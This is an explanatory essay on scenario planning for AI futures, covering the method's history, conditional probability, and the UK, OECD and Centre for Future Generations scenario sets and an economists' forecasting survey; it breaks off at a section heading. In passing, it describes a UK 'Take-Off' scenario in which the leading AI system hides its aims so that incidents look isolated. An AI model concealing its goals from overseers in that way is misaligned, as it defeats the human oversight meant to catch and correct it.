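# Scenario planning for AI futures: choosing the condition, stating probabilities and adding national branches

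## Scenarios, forecasts and conditional probability

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future by working out several ways events could unfold. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) dates its first use to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation (a think tank that worked mainly on defence) took it up. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence have adopted it because they face large decisions and disagree about how fast the technology will move.

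A scenario is a coherent description of how the future could go, and it need not carry a probability. One scenario might describe a future in which AI systems can do most office work by 2030, firms stop hiring graduates, and governments pay for retraining with a new tax on computing. A forecast gives a probability that something will happen, and someone can check it later. An example is "There is a 15% chance that US unemployment will be above 10% in December 2030." In January 2031, anyone can look up the December rate. One result will not refute a claim of 15%, but a long run of such claims will show whether the forecaster's 15% events happen about 15% of the time. The scenario can't be tested this way, because its writer claimed only that those events could happen.

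Practitioners hold scenarios to other standards. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects five from the literature. Each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects, and the set should contain futures that differ in structure rather than variations on one base case. A story in which an oil cartel falls apart while its embargo stays in force, for example, is not consistent. "Plausible" means only that the scenario could happen, and analysts treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. This can be misread as giving each of three scenarios a one-in-three chance, when the planner has chosen not to assign probabilities.

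Usage is often looser than this. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) begins with complaints about confusion over definitions and methods, and sorts the techniques into three main schools.

### From RAND to Shell

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the scenario method to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND. In 1957 Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann asked defence analysts to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random fluctuation and can be handled mathematically. "Real uncertainty" comes from the assumptions and objectives that people bring to a problem, such as how they weigh a soldier's life against a civilian's, and calculating probabilities cannot remove it. In 1961 Kahn left RAND and helped to start the Hudson Institute,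 another think tank, where he promoted scenarios as a tool for real uncertainty. He wanted them to show exactly how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent, divert or encourage it.

Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's approach and tried it there before he took charge of the whole group's studies of the business environment in 1971. In *Scenarios*, the first of his two articles on the work, Wack (1985) objected to forecasts because they are right more often than not. They usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they work until the world changes and then fail just when a company needs them most. He cited the summer of 1981, when the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

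Wack's own first scenarios were not much use either. In France his team combined two obvious unknowns, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, and got four futures with no guidance on what to do about any of them. The first scenarios for the whole group had the same problem. The remedy was to separate what events had already settled from what was still open. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which will predictably reach the towns downstream within days. In the oil market, this approach showed that no exporting country had both large reserves and the capacity to quickly spend the income from pumping them, so the producers would eventually hold output back and the price would rise.

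In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios. One family assumed a supply disruption in 1975 and varied the response to it. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow turn up, and its job was to show managers how much they would have to believe for business to go on as usual. One of its members required three miracles. The first was in exploration: Shell's staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that demand in 1985 would require, but only a very small chance that all the provinces would do so together. (With three provinces and independent finds, to pick numbers for illustration, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3%.)

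This is an argument from probability, which is at odds with how the tradition is usually described. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell-style scenario planning was never really about predicting the future, and Chermack and colleagues also present it as a method that does without prediction. Yet Wack described the disruption family as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team considered a steep price rise certain, with only its date, its size and people's reactions still open. A set of scenarios can therefore contain a forecast even when nobody has assigned a percentage to any of them.

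The embargo came in October 1973, well before the date in the scenarios. According to Wack, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after the planners presented them. Fosbrook goes further, questioning whether the scenarios were directly connected to Shell's later success. She argues that business publishers with an interest in selling the method did much to build its reputation.

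The method spread beyond Shell. In 1995 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker summarized it for executives in *Scenario Planning*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. He recommended identifying basic trends and uncertainties and constructing a variety of futures from them, to counter overconfidence and tunnel vision. He listed artificial intelligence among the developments whose effects over the coming decades he thought were as hard to assess as those of air power had been in the 1920s.

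### Scenarios about AI

In 2021, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an early and widely read AI scenario. He wrote one story rather than a set of alternatives, describing the technology year by year from 2022 to 2026.

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research organisation, made a general case for scenario planning, starting with the weakness of the alternatives. AI experts disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth, and in a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues their answers also changed with the wording of the question. Skilled forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, but no past case resembles the arrival of AI that transforms the economy. In a 2019 tournament on AI questions, the forecasting site Metaculus narrowly beat chance according to one analysis, though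 a second analysis, of different questions, rated it higher. The Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts debate for months with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in prediction, but the two groups' estimates of AI risk did not converge.

These results come from a handful of exercises, some of them several years old, so they don't make forecasts about AI worthless. But newer forecasts still disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, compares estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. The latest large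 expert survey it cites has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different definitions explain some of that spread, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Convergence Analysis proposes testing a strategy against several futures instead of planning for only one. The results help identify which questions are worth forecasting. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, someone has to judge which group is more likely, so the method complements forecasting but doesn't replace it.

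A scenario in this scheme is a combination of settings on a few uncertain features of the world. The economist Antonin Korinek used one feature, the arrival of AGI, with three settings: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about 5 years. The AI company Anthropic used the difficulty of making AI safe, also with three settings. Combining the two features gives nine scenarios, some of which look different from what either feature alone would suggest. For example, a planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, other things equal, but prefer the earlier date if safety turns out to be easy.

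The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different courses of AI development, got 486 combinations from five features and resorted to examining the features mostly one at a time. Kilian and colleagues got 15,116,544 combinations from 14 features. They surveyed experts on each feature and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. This method is ingenious, but it relies on expert forecasts again. Convergence Analysis grants that anyone who distrusts those forecasts has equal reason to distrust the four scenarios as predictions.

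### The share of which futures?

Scenarios and probabilities can also meet in a more deliberate way. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given course of action would shift that chance, and they recommend conditional questions instead: how does the outlook change under this investment policy, or under that diplomatic one? A scenario exercise can do the same with the pace of AI. It assumes that progress is rapid, say, and asks how likely various outcomes are on that assumption. The assumption is the exercise's condition, and the answer is a conditional probability:

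P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The left side reads "the probability of A given B". On the right, the numerator is the joint probability, the chance that A and B both occur. The denominator, P(B), measures the set of futures in which B occurs. The conditional probability is a share of that set, which can also be called the denominator. If P(B) is zero, the fraction is undefined, since there are no futures to take a share of.

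Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, which differ in how fast AI progresses and whether large job losses occur. The numbers in this example are invented.

| AI progress | Futures | With large job losses | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Moderate | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Slow | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The rapid, moderate and slow futures form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so their probabilities (20%, 50% and 30%) sum to 100%. Four different percentages about rapid progress and job losses can be derived from this table.

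- P(losses | rapid) = 12/20 = 60%. If progress is rapid, how likely are large job losses?
- P(losses and rapid) = 12/100 = 12%. How likely is it that progress is rapid and large job losses also occur?
- P(losses) = 25/100 = 25%. How likely are large job losses, whatever the pace of progress?
- P(rapid | losses) = 12/25 = 48%. If large job losses occur, how likely is it that progress was rapid?

All four percentages are correct. The 60%, the 12% and the 48% are the same 12 futures divided by 20, 100 and 25 futures respectively. The 25% is the overall probability, with no condition attached, and is the sum of the joint probabilities in the three rows (12% + 10% + 3%). Someone without the joint probabilities can calculate it by weighting each conditional probability by the probability of its condition: (20% × 60%) + (50% × 20%) + (30% × 10%) = 25%.

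A newspaper that printed the 60% figure as "60% chance of mass job losses" would report more than twice the overall risk. A labour ministry that saw the 60% and prepared for job losses only under rapid progress would miss 13 of the 25 futures with large losses, because those 13 have moderate or slow progress. Job losses are three times as common under rapid progress as under moderate progress, but there are many more moderate futures.

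The 60% is the probability of large job losses given rapid AI progress, while the 48% is the probability of rapid progress given large job losses. Rapid progress has an initial probability of 20%, and someone who learns only that large job losses have occurred should raise it to 48%. The losses are evidence about the pace of AI here, but they did not cause it. Conditional probabilities describe associations, and showing that one thing causes another takes a further argument.

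The 60% does not depend on how likely rapid progress is, which explains much of its appeal to people who write scenarios. If the rapid row shrinks to 5 futures, with losses in 3 of them, P(losses | rapid) is still 60%, but the joint probability drops from 12% to 3%. A sceptic who thinks rapid progress very unlikely and an enthusiast who expects it can therefore agree on the conditional figure and argue about the rest separately.

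There are three main views on how much of this arithmetic an AI scenario should include. The first is that planners should describe several futures without giving any of them a probability, as the UK government has done in its AI scenarios, because the aim is to find policies that work in all of them. The second is that a scenario's writers should say how likely it is and how likely the outcomes within it are, because decision-makers need those probabilities. The third is that planners should focus on working out in depth one future in which AI progresses rapidly, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did in *AI 2027*, because that future has the highest stakes and leaves the least time to prepare.

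## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Planners who leave probabilities out of AI scenarios usually appeal to "deep uncertainty", which is closely related to Kahn's "real uncertainty". Under deep uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, which more data and calculation cannot resolve. On this view, anyone who gives an AI scenario a 15% probability is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

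Another argument is that planners may misuse probabilities. If officials read that one scenario has a 60% chance and another 5%, they will be tempted to plan for the first and forget the second, even if the second would do far more damage. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* warns that putting numbers on intrinsic uncertainties often leads to paralysis, and that managers can easily dismiss unlikely events or make too much of them. Leaving out probabilities may not solve this, since a vivid story about runaway AI can get too much attention without one.

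The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios and decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and study the decisions that could lead there, rather than compare the odds. This reason would apply even if good probability estimates were available.

### How the UK government builds its scenarios

The UK team first applied its method to AI in 2023, working quickly to have results ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes each step. With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 important and uncertain factors, such as whether developers would run short of computing power and how much global conflict there would be. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": the capability of AI systems, who owns and can access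 them, their safety, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate.

For each of the five uncertainties, the team wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome is AI that improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight, and the high outcome is an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. The team conceded that two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistically crude, but it needed a manageable number of scenarios. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties still give 32 combinations.

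To cut these down, the team used general morphological analysis, a method for problems in which several variables interact. The analyst lists the possible settings of each variable, compares the settings two at a time, and strikes out pairs that cannot sensibly occur together. Any combination that contains a struck pair goes too. With five uncertainties there are 40 pairs to compare. Striking out just one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can be set in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. (With so few variables there are more pairs than combinations, but a pair is much easier to judge than a whole future.)

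This check left 13 combinations, and experts then voted to help pick the five that made the most diverse and interesting set. The team turned each into a full narrative and put back the detail that the two-way settings had removed.

This process still involves judgements about probability, because the team removed combinations that were merely implausible as well as pairs that contradict each other by definition. In effect, the team separated combinations it considered too unlikely from all the rest, and did not distinguish among the rest by likelihood. These judgements can be debatable. Experts in the workshops thought that low cooperation between countries fitted best with less safe AI, yet the final set includes a scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", with the lowest possible score for cooperation and the highest for safety.

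The June 2026 update keeps the method but has six uncertainties, because it now treats labour displacement separately from adoption. The team scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six and groups the scenarios by how fast AI capabilities advance.

| Scenario | Progress to 2030 | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
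| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scale covers the range of plausible outcomes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026. If progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and if it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of these tasks.

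The table also shows why the team did not write just one scenario for each speed. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs outright, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. A planner who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know which of these scenarios to prepare for.

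The Government Office for Science treats estimates of likelihood as outside the scope of the exercise. It also says that the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could pass from one into another. A country could spend 2028 in Augmented Growth and 2030 in Take-Off, for example. Percentages need to sum to 100% only when scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so anyone who wanted to add probabilities would first have to redraw the boundaries between these scenarios.

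Still, like Wack's scenarios at Shell, the report contains some forecasts. One of its key findings is that a few large companies will probably maintain or increase their dominance of the most advanced AI up to 2030. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so the finding implies that the team considers this scenario less likely than not, at least in that respect.

### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

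The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, takes a narrower approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The report sets out four scenarios for what AI systems will be able to do, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It does not follow the effects through the economy or world politics.

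The paper attaches measurements to each scenario. One is the longest software task that AI can complete more than half the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. If progress stalls, the figure doubles once from its 2025 level and then stays at 4 hours. If progress continues, it keeps doubling at the recent rate and reaches 24 days by mid-2030. If progress accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before and the figure passes a month. The paper also scores AI on nine abilities, with 5 as roughly human level. If progress stalls, all nine end up at 2 or 3. If it accelerates, seven reach 5, while physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4.

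For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Progress might stall because larger models stop yielding better results, for example, but some useful new algorithms will probably appear by 2030 anyway. They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assign no probabilities. The nine experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. Some thought that AI far beyond human ability was plausible by 2030, and others doubted that AI would match humans even decades from now.

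This is good evidence that nobody knows. But the interviewers also asked what level of performance the experts expected in 2030, and the answers fell in the two middle scenarios, slowing and continuing progress. The paper includes both this expectation and the claim that all four scenarios are plausible, and a policymaker could reasonably want to act on the expectation.

The scenario of stalled progress also became outdated quickly. It was based on information up to October 2025, but by February 2026, when the paper came out, AI systems could already complete software tasks of about 12 hours, according to figures the Government Office for Science takes from METR, which tests AI systems. That is three times the length the scenario allows for mid-2030. These tests cover a narrow kind of work and count a task as within reach at a 50% success rate, so progress could still stall, but at a higher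 level. Even so, new data can reduce this kind of uncertainty, though not remove it. Someone who had given the scenario a 20% chance could now lower that number, whereas in a set without probabilities the scenario is either included or excluded until somebody rewrites it.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The Centre arranges them by the speed of AI progress and by whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. It acknowledges that the dimensions are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

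The speed-and-concentration map is mainly a guide for readers. To build the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The morphological method saves labour because nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers but only 144 pairs of answers to check. The Centre discarded pairs and triplets that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

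Its examples show how much those three grounds differ. If an American developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, then by definition the best American developer can't be less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The Centre also ruled out an all-out AI race between the US and China in any future where AI doesn't speed up AI research, on the grounds that governments would lack a strong enough motive. This is a claim about how governments behave, and it removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Someone who thinks governments could race merely because they expect such a speed-up would want many of those combinations back.

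Of the grounds for choosing scenarios, relevance matters most to anyone inclined to infer probabilities from the result. The Centre left out futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The ten endings are therefore not a representative sample of what could happen. The number that contain a disaster caused by freely available models reflects what the Centre thought worth preparing for and cannot be used to estimate how often such disasters would occur.

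All three sets run from a slowdown to a take-off, but they are not independent, so their agreement doesn't separately confirm that range. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre's scenarios, and the Centre took the UK government's use of morphological analysis as support for using it too. The UK's AI Security Institute worked on the 2026 UK scenarios, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees. The UK's Take-Off and the OECD's accelerating scenario contain the same sentence about what robots can do.

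The OECD scenarios also contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a notice published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Hobbs and colleagues in turn thank that report's writers for their input. Sharing work like this is sensible, but a future missing from one set of scenarios could then easily be missing from all of them.

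### What readers do with a set that has no weights

A planner with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, and that decision implies some view of how likely each one is. If the writers give no probabilities, readers may assume their own without noticing.

Equal weights depend on how the writers divided up the future. Take-Off gets 20% if the five UK scenarios are weighted equally, but 33% if the three speeds of progress are, although nothing about AI has changed. The OECD's four scenarios would give accelerating progress 25%, although the OECD defines it differently. Equal weights also give no chance to whatever the writers left out. The 2023 UK set had no largely benign scenario, because the team wanted futures that would put policies under strain (and so assumed no new UK policy), but the team said that better futures were possible.

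Other readers may take the middle of the range as the default, partly because a name like "progress continues" sounds like business as usual. In the OECD's version, it means AI that can carry out many month-long professional projects on a computer with only general direction from a person. The OECD's experts also tended towards the middle, but they had reasons for doing so, whereas these readers would be choosing it out of habit.

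Experiments could show how common these habits are. A useful one would give two groups of officials the same scenarios, with probabilities for only one group, and compare the plans they wrote. The 2023 UK project commissioned a simpler study, in which a research company asked members of the public about the scenarios, including how plausible each one seemed. The Government Office for Science reports that participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. That suggests that people don't approach scenarios without probabilities neutrally, but the study was small and quick, and it doesn't show what probabilities the participants had in mind or whether numbers from the writers would have changed them.

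### Testing a policy without weights

People who favour scenarios without probabilities reply, with good reason, that a planner often doesn't need them. The planner can test a policy against each scenario, as Convergence Analysis proposes, and note where it fails and who gains or loses. The UK team calls this stress testing. A policy that does acceptably in every scenario is robust, however likely each scenario is. If a policy fails in one scenario, the planner can try to repair it and test it again.

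The 2023 exercise identified a few "low regret" actions that looked worthwhile in all five scenarios: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and building international collaboration. These are reasonable, but few governments would have opposed them before reading the scenarios.

However, a policy can be tested only against the futures on the list. In the Long Now Foundation's *Scenario Planning for the Long Term*, a speaker from the Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy, recalls a meeting about Mexico at which his colleagues presented a good scenario, a better one and a best one. Any investment plan could have passed a test against those three scenarios, but the peso collapsed two weeks later. The speaker blamed a lack of diversity in the room, and more varied participants would probably have helped. Assigning probabilities to the three scenarios would not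 have helped unless someone had asked how likely it was that none of them would happen.

Choices are harder when a policy that protects against one scenario does harm in another. The 2023 report lists several such choices separately from its low-regret actions, including how freely available powerful AI models should be. In Transformation Economy, one of the 2026 scenarios, two American companies supply most of the world's AI, the freely available models are about 18 months behind, and much of the profit leaves the UK. Support for open models would make the country less dependent on those companies. In Open Frontier, another 2026 scenario, open models are already excellent, but criminals and hostile states remove their safeguards and use them for cyberattacks, so the same support would make things worse. Stress testing is a very good way to find this conflict, but it can't determine which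 choice to make.

An example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first trains people to use AI safely. The second keeps hospitals, power grids and payment systems able to run without AI, which is expensive and has little benefit unless AI systems go badly wrong. The figures are net benefits on a common scale.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
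|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Backup systems | −4 | −2 | 17 |

Training beats having no programme in every column, so a robustness test is enough to reject "no programme", whatever the probabilities. The choice between training and backup systems does depend on the probabilities, because backup systems score 5 lower than training if progress slows or continues and 15 higher if it takes off.

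Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities, but here two of these rules give different answers. One is to pick the policy whose worst result is least bad. The worst result for training is 1 and for backup systems −4, so this rule favours training. Another is to pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result any policy could have achieved in that scenario. Training has a regret of 15 if progress takes off, while backup systems never have a regret above 5, so this rule favours backup systems. If the writers had left out the take-off scenario, both rules would favour training. Deciding which scenarios to include therefore affects the choice of policy much as assigning probabilities would have.

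The government might avoid choosing now by starting with training and switching to backup systems at the first signs of a take-off. The Government Office for Science advises planners to work out how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they should monitor. Waiting is often the best answer, but it requires clear signs and enough time to act on them. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes human experts from 2029, and the leading system hides its aims so well that each incident looks isolated or spurious. A government that waited for proof would probably start building backup systems too late.

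If the government must choose now, backup systems are the better choice on average when 15 × *p* is greater than 5 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that progress takes off. This is true when *p* is above 25%. A reader who gave equal weight to the five UK scenarios would put *p* at 20% and choose training, while one who gave equal weight to the three speeds would put it at 33% and choose backup systems. The government doesn't need a precise probability, but it does need to judge whether *p* is above or below 25%, and scenarios without probabilities leave that judgement to the reader.

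## The case for scenarios with probabilities

Somebody has to judge how likely a take-off is before a government can choose between training and backup systems. The scenarios' writers are usually better placed to judge this than the officials who read them, because the writers have spent months on the subject and know what each scenario leaves out. That is the main reason for publishing probabilities. Publication also lets other people criticise the writers' estimates.

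Advocates of probabilities also argue that readers misunderstand scenarios without them, for instance by mistaking an extreme case for the expected one. Climate researchers have argued about this since 2001.

### The climate dispute

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Their writers called all 40 equally sound and gave none a probability. A year later the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. Writing in Nature in 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers could do little with this range unless they knew how likely its upper end was. He argued that if specialists didn't estimate the odds, people who knew less would do it.

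Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that a probability in the natural sciences can rest on repeated measurements, but emissions in 2100 depend on inventions and political choices that nobody can sample, so a percentage would be expert opinion that looked like science. Emissions also depend on how readers of the scenarios respond. A government told that high emissions were 70% likely might cut them. Making the probability conditional on a policy, such as no new climate laws, avoids this second difficulty but not the first.

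Schneider's worry about misreading proved justified. A newer set of climate pathways included RCP8.5, which had very high emissions. In Nature in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers and journalists kept calling it "business as usual". Its designers had meant it to explore a high-risk future, and it would require coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5, and asked people to label it an unlikely worst case.

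This is good evidence for labels but weaker evidence for percentages. The word "unlikely" might have prevented much of the confusion, and Hausfather and Peters didn't need a precise figure to see the mistake.

### A survey with three speeds of AI progress

For AI, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) went well beyond labels. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of their results combine the company employees and policy researchers into a group of 52 "AI experts". The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight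 to economists from underrepresented groups.

Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. These are some of the details:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and produces improvements, not revolutions | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
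| Freelance software jobs | Handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all of those that take up to 5 days | Is at least as good as any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

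The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the AI is roughly as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay for the same time.

The slow scenario still assumes progress after 2025. In software, at least, the 12-hour tasks in METR's tests suggest that AI was already close to this scenario while the survey was running, although those tests don't measure cost or whether a client would accept the work.

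Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy experts choosing, at the end of 2030, the scenario that best matched the world. Respondents then gave the probability that each scenario "will be the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts". Unlike asking directly how likely each scenario is, this makes it possible to settle the question later and matches every future to a scenario. For example, a world with brilliant software and clumsy robots fits none of the descriptions, but the panel would still have to choose the closest one.

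The average answers were as follows.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups gave very similar answers, but people within them disagreed widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Respondents also saw an earlier group of experts' average figures of about 30%, 48% and 22%, which were expected shares of a panel's votes rather than probabilities of winning the vote. The economists did not simply copy these figures, since their 14% for rapid progress is well below the earlier 22%, but the figures may still have influenced them.

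### Growth with and without a condition

The respondents also forecast the US economy, first with no condition and then assuming that each scenario in turn had come true. The table gives their median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. The last column is calculated from the published figures and is not a survey result.

| Group and period | No condition | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average |
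|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Economists, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| AI experts, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| AI experts, 2045–49 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

The figures for 2045–49 cover only the last five years before 2050, though they are easy to mistake for average growth between now and then.

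Even in a world where AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work, the median economist expects growth of 3.5%, somewhat below the US average for 1951–73. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey for general readers, calculates that this would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than it would be under the forecast with no condition. Work would change more noticeably. Economists expect the share of American adults who have or are looking for a job to fall from about 62% now to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid.

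The economists expected so little extra growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that decades passed before electricity and personal computers showed up in productivity figures. Some also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth rates the survey displayed prominently.

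### Testing whether the forecasts fit together

If the scenarios form a partition, the forecasts with and without a condition have to be consistent. For averages, the rule is the same one that turned the conditional probabilities of job losses into an overall probability:

average growth = sum over the scenarios of P(scenario) × average growth in that scenario

For the economists' forecasts for 2045–49, this gives (0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.8) + (0.140 × 3.5), or about 2.6%, which seems consistent with their unconditional forecast of 2.5%.

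The averaging rule requires the growth forecasts to cover the same period, and all four are for 2045–49. The scenarios, however, describe AI at the end of 2030 and do not specify what happens over the next 15 years, so an economist who assumed slow progress could still expect AI to improve quickly in the 2030s. The forecasts for 2025–29 cover growth that happens before the panel would judge the technology. These differences in timing affect what the forecasts mean, but the averaging rule still applies.

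A more serious problem is that the published growth figures are medians, and the rule doesn't always hold for medians. Suppose one person gives slow progress a 40% chance with growth of 2%, moderate progress 45% with 2.5%, and rapid progress 15% with 10%. Average growth is 3.4%, but the median is 2.5%, because there is a 40% chance of growth below 2.5% and a 15% chance of growth above it. If growth under rapid progress were 20% instead, the average would rise to 4.9% and the median would stay at 2.5%.

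Taking the median across a group adds a separate difficulty. Here are three invented forecasters whose answers are each perfectly consistent:

| Forecaster | P(rapid) | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 12% | 2% | 3% |
| Ben | 50% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Carla | 50% | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| Median | 50% | 12% | 2% | 3% |

Applying the rule to the bottom row gives 7%, more than twice the median overall forecast of 3%. The medians in different columns come from different people, so the bottom row doesn't describe any one person's view, and the mismatch doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

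Consistency therefore has to be tested person by person. Neither the AI experts' gap between 3.7% and 3.0% nor the economists' close match is evidence of whether the people in those groups were consistent.

Karger and colleagues compared each person's overall forecast with the weighted average of that person's conditional forecasts, but they flagged a difference only if it was more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who predicted 2.5% overall could have conditional forecasts that averaged 15% without being flagged. A stricter check required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest of the three conditional ones, as it should whether the forecasts are medians or averages. The researchers invited experts to revise answers that failed, and dropped those that still failed. For growth in 2025–29, this removed 3 of the 69 economists and 106 of the 401 members of the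 public, who had no chance to revise. Ordinary readers may therefore find it harder to combine conditional forecasts than the people who publish them do.

### What the economists disagree about

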